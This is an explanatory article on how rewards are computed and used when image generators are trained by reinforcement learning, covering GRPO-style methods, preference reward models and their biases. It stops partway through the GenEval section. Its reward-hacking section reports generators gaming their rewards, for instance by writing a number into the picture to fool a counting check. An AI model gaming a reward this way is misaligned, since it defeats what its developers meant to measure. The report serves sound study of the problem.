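# How rewards are computed when image generators are trained by reinforcement learning

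## What does the reward do when an image generator is trained by reinforcement learning?

A text-to-image model, or generator, is a neural network that produces an image from a written prompt. Developers first pretrain it on a very large collection of captioned images, so its pictures resemble those in the collection. A pretrained model may still draw three giraffes when the prompt asks for four, misspell the words on a sign, or produce an image that matches the prompt but is ugly. So developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own output. The model draws several images for one prompt, and a separate program gives each image a number called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely and images like the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with new prompts.

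The reward is a number that can be computed by a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which images people prefer, or by a fixed rule that counts objects or compares spellings. This number is the only information about an image's quality that is used in training. How it is used to update the generator's weights depends on how the generator makes images.

### From noise to an image

Most recent image generators use a technique called flow matching. During pretraining the developer takes a real image $x_0$, draws an array of random noise $x_1$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

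$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean image and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. As $t$ increases, the mixture moves along a straight line from one to the other at the constant velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$. The network receives the mixture, the time $t$ and the prompt $c$, and training minimises the squared error of its guess at that velocity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

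If a pixel's brightness is 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise, then halfway along, at $t=0.5$, the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. Moving back from $t=0.5$ to $t=0.25$ means subtracting a quarter of the velocity, which gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The mixing formula gives the same value for $t=0.25$.

Generation runs this backwards with no image to start from. The sampler draws pure noise, gets a velocity from the network, takes a short step towards $t=0$, and repeats. If the network could predict the true line, one step would do. It can't, because many different images are compatible with the same noisy mixture, and a network trained on squared error predicts the average of their velocities. Early predictions therefore point towards something like a blur, and the picture sharpens only over many steps. The default is 40 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open model with 2.5 billion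 parameters that appears in several experiments below. Each of these is a denoising step. (In practice $x$ is usually a compressed code that a decoder turns into pixels at the end, which changes nothing in the argument.)

Older diffusion models work the same way, but with a different mixing schedule and a network that predicts the noise. Some papers index time in the opposite direction. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses $x_0$ for the noise.

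### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, so that training can raise the probability of actions that turned out well. The probability that a diffusion model produces a particular image is intractable to compute, which makes it hard to use the obvious choice of action, the whole image.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by treating every denoising step as a decision of its own. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score $r(x_0, c)$ of the finished picture. The samplers they used added a little fresh noise at each step, so the next image follows a Gaussian distribution around a mean that the network predicts,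 and a Gaussian probability is easy to write down exactly. Their method, DDPO, then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big].$$

The update makes each step in generating an image more probable in proportion to the image's final score. In practice, Black and colleagues subtracted a running average of the scores for the same prompt from each score and divided the result by the running standard deviation of those scores, so the steps that produced a below-average image became less probable.

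The formula doesn't depend on how the score was computed. In one experiment, the reward was the image's size as a JPEG file, which prompts can't control because captions rarely mention file size. In another, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text) described the picture, and the reward measured how close the description was to the prompt. At the start of training, the image generator never succeeded on some prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Such a prompt gives the generator nothing to learn from on its own, so results on it improved only through what the generator learned from easier prompts.

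In the same year, other researchers trained the generator more directly, using the gradient of the reward model. When the reward model is a neural network, it is possible to compute how a small change in each pixel would change the score, and the chain rule then gives the effect of each of the generator's weights. ReFL, the method introduced in *ImageReward* (2023), denoises normally up to a randomly chosen late step (between the 30th and 40th of 40), jumps from there to the predicted final image, scores it, and passes the gradient back through that one step. It uses only late steps because the scores of predicted images reliably separated good generations from bad ones only after about 30 steps. ReFL also includes some of the ordinary pretraining loss to keep the model from overfitting to the scores. Human judges preferred the resulting model to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 59% of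 comparisons on real users' prompts.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, passed the reward's gradient back through the entire sampling chain, or through only its last $K$ steps, and called the method DRaFT. On a score for aesthetic quality, it learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO. This is unsurprising, since DDPO must discover by trial what DRaFT gets directly from the gradient. *ImageReward*, which also uses the reward's gradient, reports that training through the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results, but Clark and colleagues found that $K=1$ gave the best reward for the computation spent.

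*ImageReFL* (2025) explains that training with the reward's gradient takes more memory and computation with every step the gradient passes through, so most implementations leave out the early steps. The reward must also be differentiable, which rules out a count of giraffes or the number of wrong letters on a sign. For these, learning from scores alone remains the simple option.

### Why a deterministic sampler leaves nothing to compare

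In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to flow-matching models. GRPO is a newer score-based algorithm that comes from work on language models. It compares each rollout (one image generated during training, together with the steps that led to it) with other rollouts for the same prompt. GRPO uses the group's average score as the expected score, which earlier algorithms of this family often trained a second network to estimate.

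Flow matching makes reinforcement learning harder because its standard sampler is deterministic. The sampler follows an ordinary differential equation, $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$, so every later step is fixed once the starting noise is drawn. At each step the policy puts all its probability on a single next state, which leaves no alternative steps to compare, and the ratio of probabilities that GRPO needs takes a lot of computation. The problem is most severe in DanceGRPO, which starts every image in a group from the same noise. A deterministic sampler would then return a dozen copies of one picture, all with the same score. Xue and colleagues found that using separate starting noise made training on video unstable and led the model to exploit the reward.

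Both teams replaced the equation with a stochastic one. In the form that Liu and colleagues use,

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is a small random kick, $\sigma_t$ sets its size, and $dt$ is negative because the clock runs down from 1 to 0. The expression in round brackets looks arbitrary until one substitutes the definitions of $x_t$ and $v$. Everything cancels except $x_1$, so the expression is the network's current estimate of the noise in the picture. Each step therefore removes somewhat more noise than the ordinary sampler would, and then puts some fresh noise back in. The amounts balance, and at every moment the images as a population have the same distribution as before. What has changed is that a single image can now turn left or right along the way. Liu and colleagues prove the equivalence with the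 Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of probability moves under drift and noise: they solve for the drift that makes the noisy cloud evolve exactly like the deterministic one.

The proof assumes continuous time, so a real sampler, which takes steps of length $h$, matches the original model only approximately. The next state at each step follows a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma_t^2 h$, so its probability is as easy to compute as in DDPO. The stochastic images looked the same as the deterministic ones at 40 steps, but at 10 steps colours drifted and fine detail blurred.

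The amount of noise needs tuning. *Flow-GRPO* sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which adds most of the randomness early in sampling. With $a=0.1$, the reward rose slowly because there was too little exploration. Raising $a$ to 0.7 made the reward rise faster, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no additional gain. At much higher values, the images degraded so badly that every reward was zero and training failed. *DanceGRPO* uses the same family of equations with a noise level of 0.3. At higher levels, the trained model sometimes produced noisy images.

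### From scores to an update

Given a group of $G$ images with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO computes for each one an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Take four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.20; a quarter of that is 0.05, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.224. Dividing gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Software that divides by three instead of four gets a standard deviation of 0.258 and slightly smaller advantages.)

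Adding ten points to every score in a group, or doubling them all, has no effect on training, so a reward model can score images far too high or too low without consequence as long as its errors are the same for the whole group. Training makes the image that scored 0.6 more likely only because the others in its group scored lower. If the others had scored 0.9, training would make the same image less likely. If all the scores are equal, there is no training signal, and if they are nearly equal, the formula divides by a very small number and magnifies the tiny differences between them.

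The advantage then applies to every denoising step of its image. The image with the score of 0.8 passes +1.34 to all of its steps, including any that made it worse. The objective that training maximises is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

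$$\rho_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)}{p_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of a step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. The two probabilities differ because generating images takes a lot of compute, so trainers make several updates from one batch (four in *DanceGRPO*). When an advantage is positive, raising $\rho$ raises the objective only until $\rho$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$. Beyond that, the clipped term is the smaller one, and its gradient is zero because it is constant. For a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Clipping thus limits how much one unusually good batch can change the model. Both DDPO and *DanceGRPO* set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, which makes the permitted range very narrow.

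The last term is the KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Since both policies take Gaussian steps of equal spread, the formula collapses to something simple:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{h}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big)^2 \big\|v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\big\|^2 .$$

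The penalty is the squared difference between the new and old velocity predictions, times a weight that depends on the step. It does not measure image quality, so it penalizes equally large changes equally, whether users would love or hate them. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward. Liu and colleagues use 0.04 for their rule-based rewards and 0.01 for a preference model. Xue and colleagues saw little difference without the penalty and leave it out by default.

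In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers that build on this recipe. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still starts from the same straight-line mixture, clipped ratio and KL term.

### What the two methods achieved

*Flow-GRPO* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards, with 24 images in each group. The GenEval reward uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. The text reward compares the letters in the image with the letters in the prompt. The PickScore reward is a model of human preference. These are the results with the KL penalty in place:

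| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

The composition result rose from 63% to 95%, and the text rendering result rose from 59% to 92%. The survey by Liu, He and Li mistakenly describes the first gain as one in text rendering.

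The trained model scored 0.95 on GenEval, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. The team removed duplicates of the test prompts from the training set, but the training prompts still came from GenEval's own scripts and the reward from GenEval's own detector, so the model had practised the same kind of task it was tested on. Results on less familiar tasks show that it learned something general about counting and placement, though less well than the 0.95 suggests. On object classes absent from training, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects got five or six right 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a different benchmark of composition, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for texture fell slightly.

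Cutting the sampler from 40 denoising steps per image to 10 during training made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images had the blur and colour drift already mentioned, but GRPO only needs the reward to distinguish better images from worse ones, even if all of them are bad. The model went back to 40 steps at test time.

*DanceGRPO* ran broader tests, covering older diffusion models as well as flow models and video as well as images, with more than 10,000 prompts and groups of 12. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on HPS-v2.1, another model of human preference, raised that score from 0.239 to 0.365. DDPO reached 0.297, and ReFL, which can use this reward's gradient, reached 0.357. When Xue and colleagues put DDPO's objective into the stochastic flow sampler, training always diverged. They credit their own method's stability to computing advantages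 within each prompt's group and sharing the starting noise, among other changes. The model still learned when they replaced the preference score with a 1 above a threshold and a 0 below, which discards most of the information in the score.

### The reward as a weight on the ordinary loss

All of this is done to give each denoising step a probability. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by returning to the flow-matching loss from pretraining. The reward determines how each generated image contributes to that loss.

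The raw scores first become weights between 0 and 1:

$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r^{\mathrm{raw}} - \mathrm{mean}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where the mean is that of the group and $Z$ is a scale such as the standard deviation of all rewards. With $Z = 0.4$, the four images from before get weights of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The training program then adds noise to each finished image, exactly as in pretraining, and minimises

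$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\|v_\theta^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v_\theta^{-} - v\|^2,$$

$$v_\theta^{+} = (1-\beta)\,v^{\mathrm{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^{-} = (1+\beta)\,v^{\mathrm{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta .$$

This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient. Set it to 1 and the notation becomes readable: $v^+$ is the new model's prediction, and $v^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old model's prediction. For a good image, the loss pulls the new prediction towards the velocity that would reproduce that image. For a bad one it pulls the mirror image there, which drives the prediction itself the opposite way. For a single image one can find the minimum by hand:

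$$v_\theta = v^{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,\big(v - v^{\mathrm{old}}\big).$$

With $\beta=1$, the image of weight 0.875 moves the prediction three quarters of the way towards itself, the image of weight 0.125 moves it away from itself by the same fraction of the distance, and an image of weight 0.5 doesn't move it. Real training averages over many images and noise draws, whose effects partly cancel. Since $2r-1$ is the clipped, group-centred score, the reward plays the same role as the advantage in GRPO, and differs only in how it enters the update to the model's weights.

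The method needs only finished images and their scores, with no stochastic sampler or record of the intermediate steps. Zheng and colleagues report that on single rewards it reached its results 3 to 25 times faster than *Flow-GRPO*. GenEval rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while *Flow-GRPO* needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score of 0.24 is for the model without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With guidance, the same model scores 0.63 before this training. Part of the increase therefore recovers what guidance would have given anyway, although a model that no longer needs guidance also takes less compute to run.

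Without the loss on bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once. With language models, by contrast, training on the good samples alone is a strong baseline. The need for this loss may also help explain why Black and colleagues got clearly worse results than DDPO in 2023 when they weighted the ordinary loss by reward, using only positive weights. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the newer method to generators that predict an average velocity over a time interval.

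### Reward hacking

GRPO and *DiffusionNFT* differ in nearly every technical respect, but both update the generator using the reward score even when that score is wrong. The result is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what its designers wanted to measure. In image generation, this can reduce the quality of individual images or their variety.

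Early papers already contain good examples of generators earning high rewards in unintended ways. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, the generator eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. When they used a vision-language model to reward images for showing a given number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles with the caption "sixx ttutttas", and the model accepted the caption as evidence that there were six. Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score and got better pictures at first, but later the generator kept producing very similar high-scoring ones. They take such results as a sign of defects in the reward, and consider an efficient optimiser useful for exposing them.

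Preference models trained on human choices have the same weakness. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX, a larger flow-matching model, with HPS-v2.1 as the only reward, the HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but the images took on an unnatural, oily look. The match between image and prompt, as measured by the model CLIP, fell from 0.405 to 0.376, and GenEval accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.561.

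## How is a reward model learned from people's choices between images?

PickScore and HPS-v2.1, the preference scores in the experiments above, are computed by neural networks trained on people's votes. In each vote, a person compares two images made for the same prompt and picks the better one. The vote records only which image the person picked, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each image.

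### From a vote to a score

Most of these networks rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives every image a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} .$$

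Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one image scores 1 point higher, its chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. With a 2-point lead the chance is 88%, and with a 3-point lead it is 95%.

During training the network computes a score for both images, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. With $x_w$ for the winner and $x_l$ for the loser,

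$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(f_\theta(c, x_w) - f_\theta(c, x_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the network scored the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scored the winner 1 point below. The gradient pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with a strength equal to the probability the network gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Votes that contradict the network's prediction therefore change the network most, and a careless click on the worse image is often such a vote.

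Only differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to both images' scores changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Since people compare only images made for the same prompt, their votes don't determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 2 on another. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the mean score of the images generated for the same prompt. If two such images differ by 1.59 in PickScore, the average gain in *Flow-GRPO*, the model predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring one 83% of the time.

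The difference between two images' rewards reflects how many people prefer one to the other, not how much better the image is. If a fraction $q$ of voters prefers image A, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = q$, which makes the difference $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. That is 0.41 if 60% prefer A and 4.6 if 99% do. A small flaw that nearly everyone dislikes can therefore lower an image's reward more than a radical change of style that divides the voters.

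When all the votes on a pair go the same way, widening the preferred image's lead in score always lowers the loss, so the lead never settles at a finite value. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in a reward model that writes out its reasoning and then gives a score on a bounded scale. Under a Bradley–Terry objective, the scores of preferred images kept rising and those of rejected images kept falling, even for pairs that were already in the right order. They replaced it with an objective in which widening the lead beyond a set margin no longer lowers the loss.

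### From ImageReward to HPSv3

*ImageReward* introduced the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation in April 2023. Employees of an annotation company rated Stable Diffusion users' images on fidelity, harmlessness and match with the prompt, then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. A ranking of $k$ images contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 comparisons. The backbone (the pretrained network that a reward model builds on) was BLIP, which had learned from captioned images. A small added network turned BLIP's combined representation of the prompt and image into one number. The model overfitted quickly, and its developers got better results by freezing some of BLIP's layers.

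To collect votes from people who had a use for the images, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built the web app described in *Pick-a-Pic*. A user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. After a pick, a new image replaces the rejected one. They trained the reward model PickScore on 583,747 such comparisons by 4,375 users. For a tie, the training target is a 50% probability of preference for each image, which trains the model to give them similar scores.

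PickScore is built on CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that an image and its caption get similar lists. The score is the similarity between the prompt's list and the image's list, multiplied by a learned constant. Training adjusts CLIP so that this similarity predicts people's votes. It took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, returned to paid annotators and widened the range of images. Fifty labellers, with seven others checking their work, ranked images from nine generators along with some real photographs. ChatGPT had first rewritten the users' prompts, because many were cluttered with style words. In the source collection, 15% of prompts named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. The dataset, HPDv2, holds 798,090 choices, but this number overstates the amount of human judgement in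 it, because the training part consists of 107,515 rankings of four images, each made by one person and counted as six choices.

HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP. Its published scores are either the plain similarity, around 0.3, or a hundred times that. They leave out the constant used in training, so the rule that a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of being preferred doesn't apply to them directly.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) changed both the votes and the backbone. Its dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and includes images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, as well as high-quality photographs to mark the upper end of the scale. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except in the part of the data that came from Midjourney users' choices. Annotators first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The team then trained only on pairs where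 confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filter removes careless votes, but it also removes pairs on which careful annotators disagree.

HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model that processes the prompt and the image together. It predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' possible scores. If one image's mean score is 2 higher than the other's and each score has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted chance that people prefer it is about 82%, compared with 88% if the spread is ignored. The model can therefore predict a less certain preference without moving the mean scores closer together.

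The choice of backbone affected accuracy far more than adding the margin of error did. On the new dataset's test pairs, HPSv3 predicted 76.9% of the preferences, compared with 76.3% for the same network without the margin of error and 63.5% for a CLIP model trained under the same conditions. A smaller Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters reached 66.3%.

### The Arena reward model

The largest published set of votes used to train an image reward model comes from Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see images from two unnamed generators and vote for one. The site uses the votes to rank the generators. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They first removed careless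 voters and low-quality prompts, but did not publish how they identified careless voters. The method matters because a filter that drops people who often disagree with the majority would also drop people with unusual taste.

The backbone is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. It receives a fixed instruction, the prompt and one of the two images, followed by a marker that ends the sequence. The network's internal state at the marker is a long list of numbers computed from the whole sequence. A linear head takes a weighted sum of those numbers to produce the image's score. The model scores the other image in the same way, and both scores enter the Bradley–Terry loss. Because the model scores each image separately, it can score a single rollout after training without a second image for comparison.

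The network was trained on each vote only once, in batches of about a thousand pairs, for roughly 5,000 updates. This gave it little opportunity to memorise mistakes in individual votes.

Ban and colleagues also made small random changes to every training image. They varied brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shifted the hue slightly, and added pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little more than one step on the usual 256-level scale. They say the changes were meant to make the model robust to low-level image statistics.

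A network can use such statistics as a shortcut. If the generators that win most votes also produce slightly higher contrast, the network could predict many votes correctly from contrast alone, regardless of what the pictures show. An image generator trained on its scores could then increase its reward by raising the contrast a little. If the contrast of every training image varies at random, a difference of 2% no longer reveals which generator made the picture, so the network gains little by relying on it. The random changes are too small to hide large differences, so if voters prefer strongly saturated pictures, the model will still learn that preference. The paper's ablation experiments don't test the jitter on its own, so its effect is unknown.

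Ban and colleagues do not report how often their model correctly predicts votes it wasn't trained on. They tested it indirectly, by using it as one of several rewards to train FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters. Gemini-3.5-flash, a vision-language model, then compared the trained generator's images with the original's. The trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set, which they report as 5.6 million votes for this experiment.

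More votes seem to help, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the reward models trained on fewer votes were also updated fewer times. They were intermediate checkpoints of the same training run, so the one with 10,000 votes had been through only about ten updates. Each generator was also trained only once, and the difference between 100,000 and 500,000 votes is within the uncertainty of about 2.5 points either way.

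The comparison with PickScore is even less clear. Ban and colleagues used the same training recipe with PickScore in place of their own reward model. The Arena version had the higher win rate when Gemini-3.5-flash was the judge (64.2% against 58.1%), but the PickScore version had the higher win rate when the judge was GPT-5.4, another vision-language model (61.1% against 56.1%). Both differences are larger than the statistical uncertainty, so whether the 2026 votes made a better reward than the 2023 votes depends on which judge one trusts.

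### How often do people agree?

A model that learns from votes can't predict them better than their consistency allows. Three of the datasets come with a measurement of how often one person's choice matches another's:

| Test set | Person and person | Reward model and person |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| HPDv2 | 78.1% | 83.3% |

The rows aren't comparable. On Pick-a-Pic, a tie earns half a point and random guessing scores 56.8%. The people in that row are the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess which image a user chose without knowing the user's intentions. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, meaning that it predicted users' choices better than these outsiders did. For *ImageReward*, the 65.3% figure is for hired annotators. Its researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time.

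Averaging over many voters is enough to make a model match people better than they match each other, and Wu and colleagues explain their own result this way. Suppose that 78 of 100 people prefer image A. Two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.78² + 0.22², or 66%, while a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random voter 78% of the time. A single person still agreed with the averaged ranking in HPDv2 slightly more often than the model did (85.0% against 83.3%).

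Ma and colleagues report annotator agreement of 76.5% in their dataset and 59.9% in HPDv2. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% for HPDv2, so the two papers must be measuring different things, and the 76.5% can't go into the table.

These averages combine easy and hard comparisons. On HPDv2, people agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. The model's accuracy was 98.8% on the first pair of generators and 72.0% on the second. In reinforcement learning, every image in a group comes from the same generator and the same prompt, so the comparisons are probably more like those in the second pair, and the overall accuracy of 83.3% probably overstates how reliable the reward is for this purpose.

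Some of the disagreement between voters comes from carelessness and some from taste, and the votes alone rarely show which. The HPDv2 documentation makes the same point. A reward model that gives each image a single score has to treat a minority's consistent taste as noise. Pick-a-Pic records which user cast each vote, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons.

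### What the votes favour

Noise only makes a score less certain, but bias shifts it in a particular direction, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't remove that shift.

A reward model can become less accurate as image generators improve. The newest generators used for HPSv2's votes were DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many choices between images like these depend on blur and distorted bodies, which newer generators produce less often. HPSv2 predicted people's choices with 83.3% accuracy on its own test pairs, but with 65.3% accuracy on those from HPSv3's dataset, which include images from newer generators. PickScore's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 65.6% between the same two test sets. Part of both drops is probably because the new pairs are harder, since HPSv3 also scored 8.5 points lower on them than on the old ones, despite having trained on data similar to the new pairs.

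Voters also like colour and polish. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found that a generator trained on HPS increasingly produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. They also assembled 202 pairs in which one image was clean and the other had visible defects, such as a duplicated limb or a warped tennis racket. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and ImageReward did so in 68%. A person who looks for these defects can easily see them, but a voter who glances at two pictures may respond to the colours first.

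People's choices between images of faces are biased towards attractiveness. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, and told them that all the images were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which were similar in technical quality, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did so even when asked to judge fidelity and quality, though the effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

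Mannering and colleagues then took 100 photographs of faces and used an image-editing network to vary 40 attributes one at a time. The table gives the correlation between making a face more attractive and the score that each model assigned:

| Reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

For all of these models except ImageReward, no other attribute correlated more strongly with the score. Plain CLIP, the backbone of PickScore and HPSv2.1, showed no such pattern, which suggests that those two models learned the bias from the votes. The wording of the instructions may explain ImageReward's lower correlation. Its annotators had to judge how well an image matched the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, whereas Pick-a-Pic asked users to click the image they personally preferred. This comparison isn't conclusive,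 because the models also differ in other ways, including their backbones. The user study is better evidence that wording has an effect, because it changed only the instruction.

Other biases may already be in the backbone before it is trained on votes. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest. CLIP, which wasn't trained on preference votes, generally ranked photographs of Black people last among the racial groups. When the prompt named an occupation, the reward models' scores tracked the actual share of women in that occupation. Better instructions for voters wouldn't be enough to fix biases that a backbone learned from web captions.

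The last weakness is that a vote may not reflect how well an image matches its prompt, because it is a single verdict on the whole image and the voter may not check every detail. HPDv2's guidelines even told annotators to prefer an attractive image to a badly distorted one that matches the prompt better. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the guidelines rank a clean picture of a cat with elf ears above a blurry, malformed one. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes gives the prettier image a higher score even when it matches the prompt less well.

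Even without such instructions, a missing object decides few votes. Suppose it decides only 2% of them, and the images in those pairs are otherwise equally good. A reward model that can't detect missing objects still guesses half of these votes correctly, so its overall accuracy is only one percentage point lower than if it could detect them. Developers therefore have little reason to notice the problem from the training loss or from a test on new votes.

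In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared Arena's ranking with a direct check of the images. They broke each of 310 long, demanding prompts from Arena's users into about 30 yes-or-no questions, then had a vision-language model answer them about images from 11 leading generators. Recraft V4, 29th in Arena's ranking, came fourth of the 11, with "yes" answers to 79% of the questions about its images. Hunyuan Image 3.0, 15th in Arena's ranking, came tenth with 61%.

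Votes carry some information about whether an image shows what the prompt asked for. The rank correlation between these 11 generators' order by votes and their order by faithfulness to the prompt is about 0.65, and Ideogram V3 came last in both. *Arena-T2I Hard* therefore goes too far when it concludes that a high rank in the votes fails to predict faithfulness. But votes reflect faithfulness only as part of an overall verdict, so the score doesn't show which object was missing.

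## Can the reward check what the prompt asked for?

Some rewards directly check the image for the objects and other details the prompt asked for. Some of these use a program that extracts one kind of fact from the image, such as the number of giraffes or the letters on a sign, and compares it with the prompt. Others ask a vision-language model a list of questions about the image.

### Counting objects and comparing letters

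*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the object check that *Flow-GRPO* later used as a reward. Its 553 prompts come from six templates, such as "a photo of [number] [object]s". The blanks are filled from 80 kinds of everyday object, 11 colours, four relative positions and the numbers two to four. The template records what each prompt requires, so the program does not have to interpret language.

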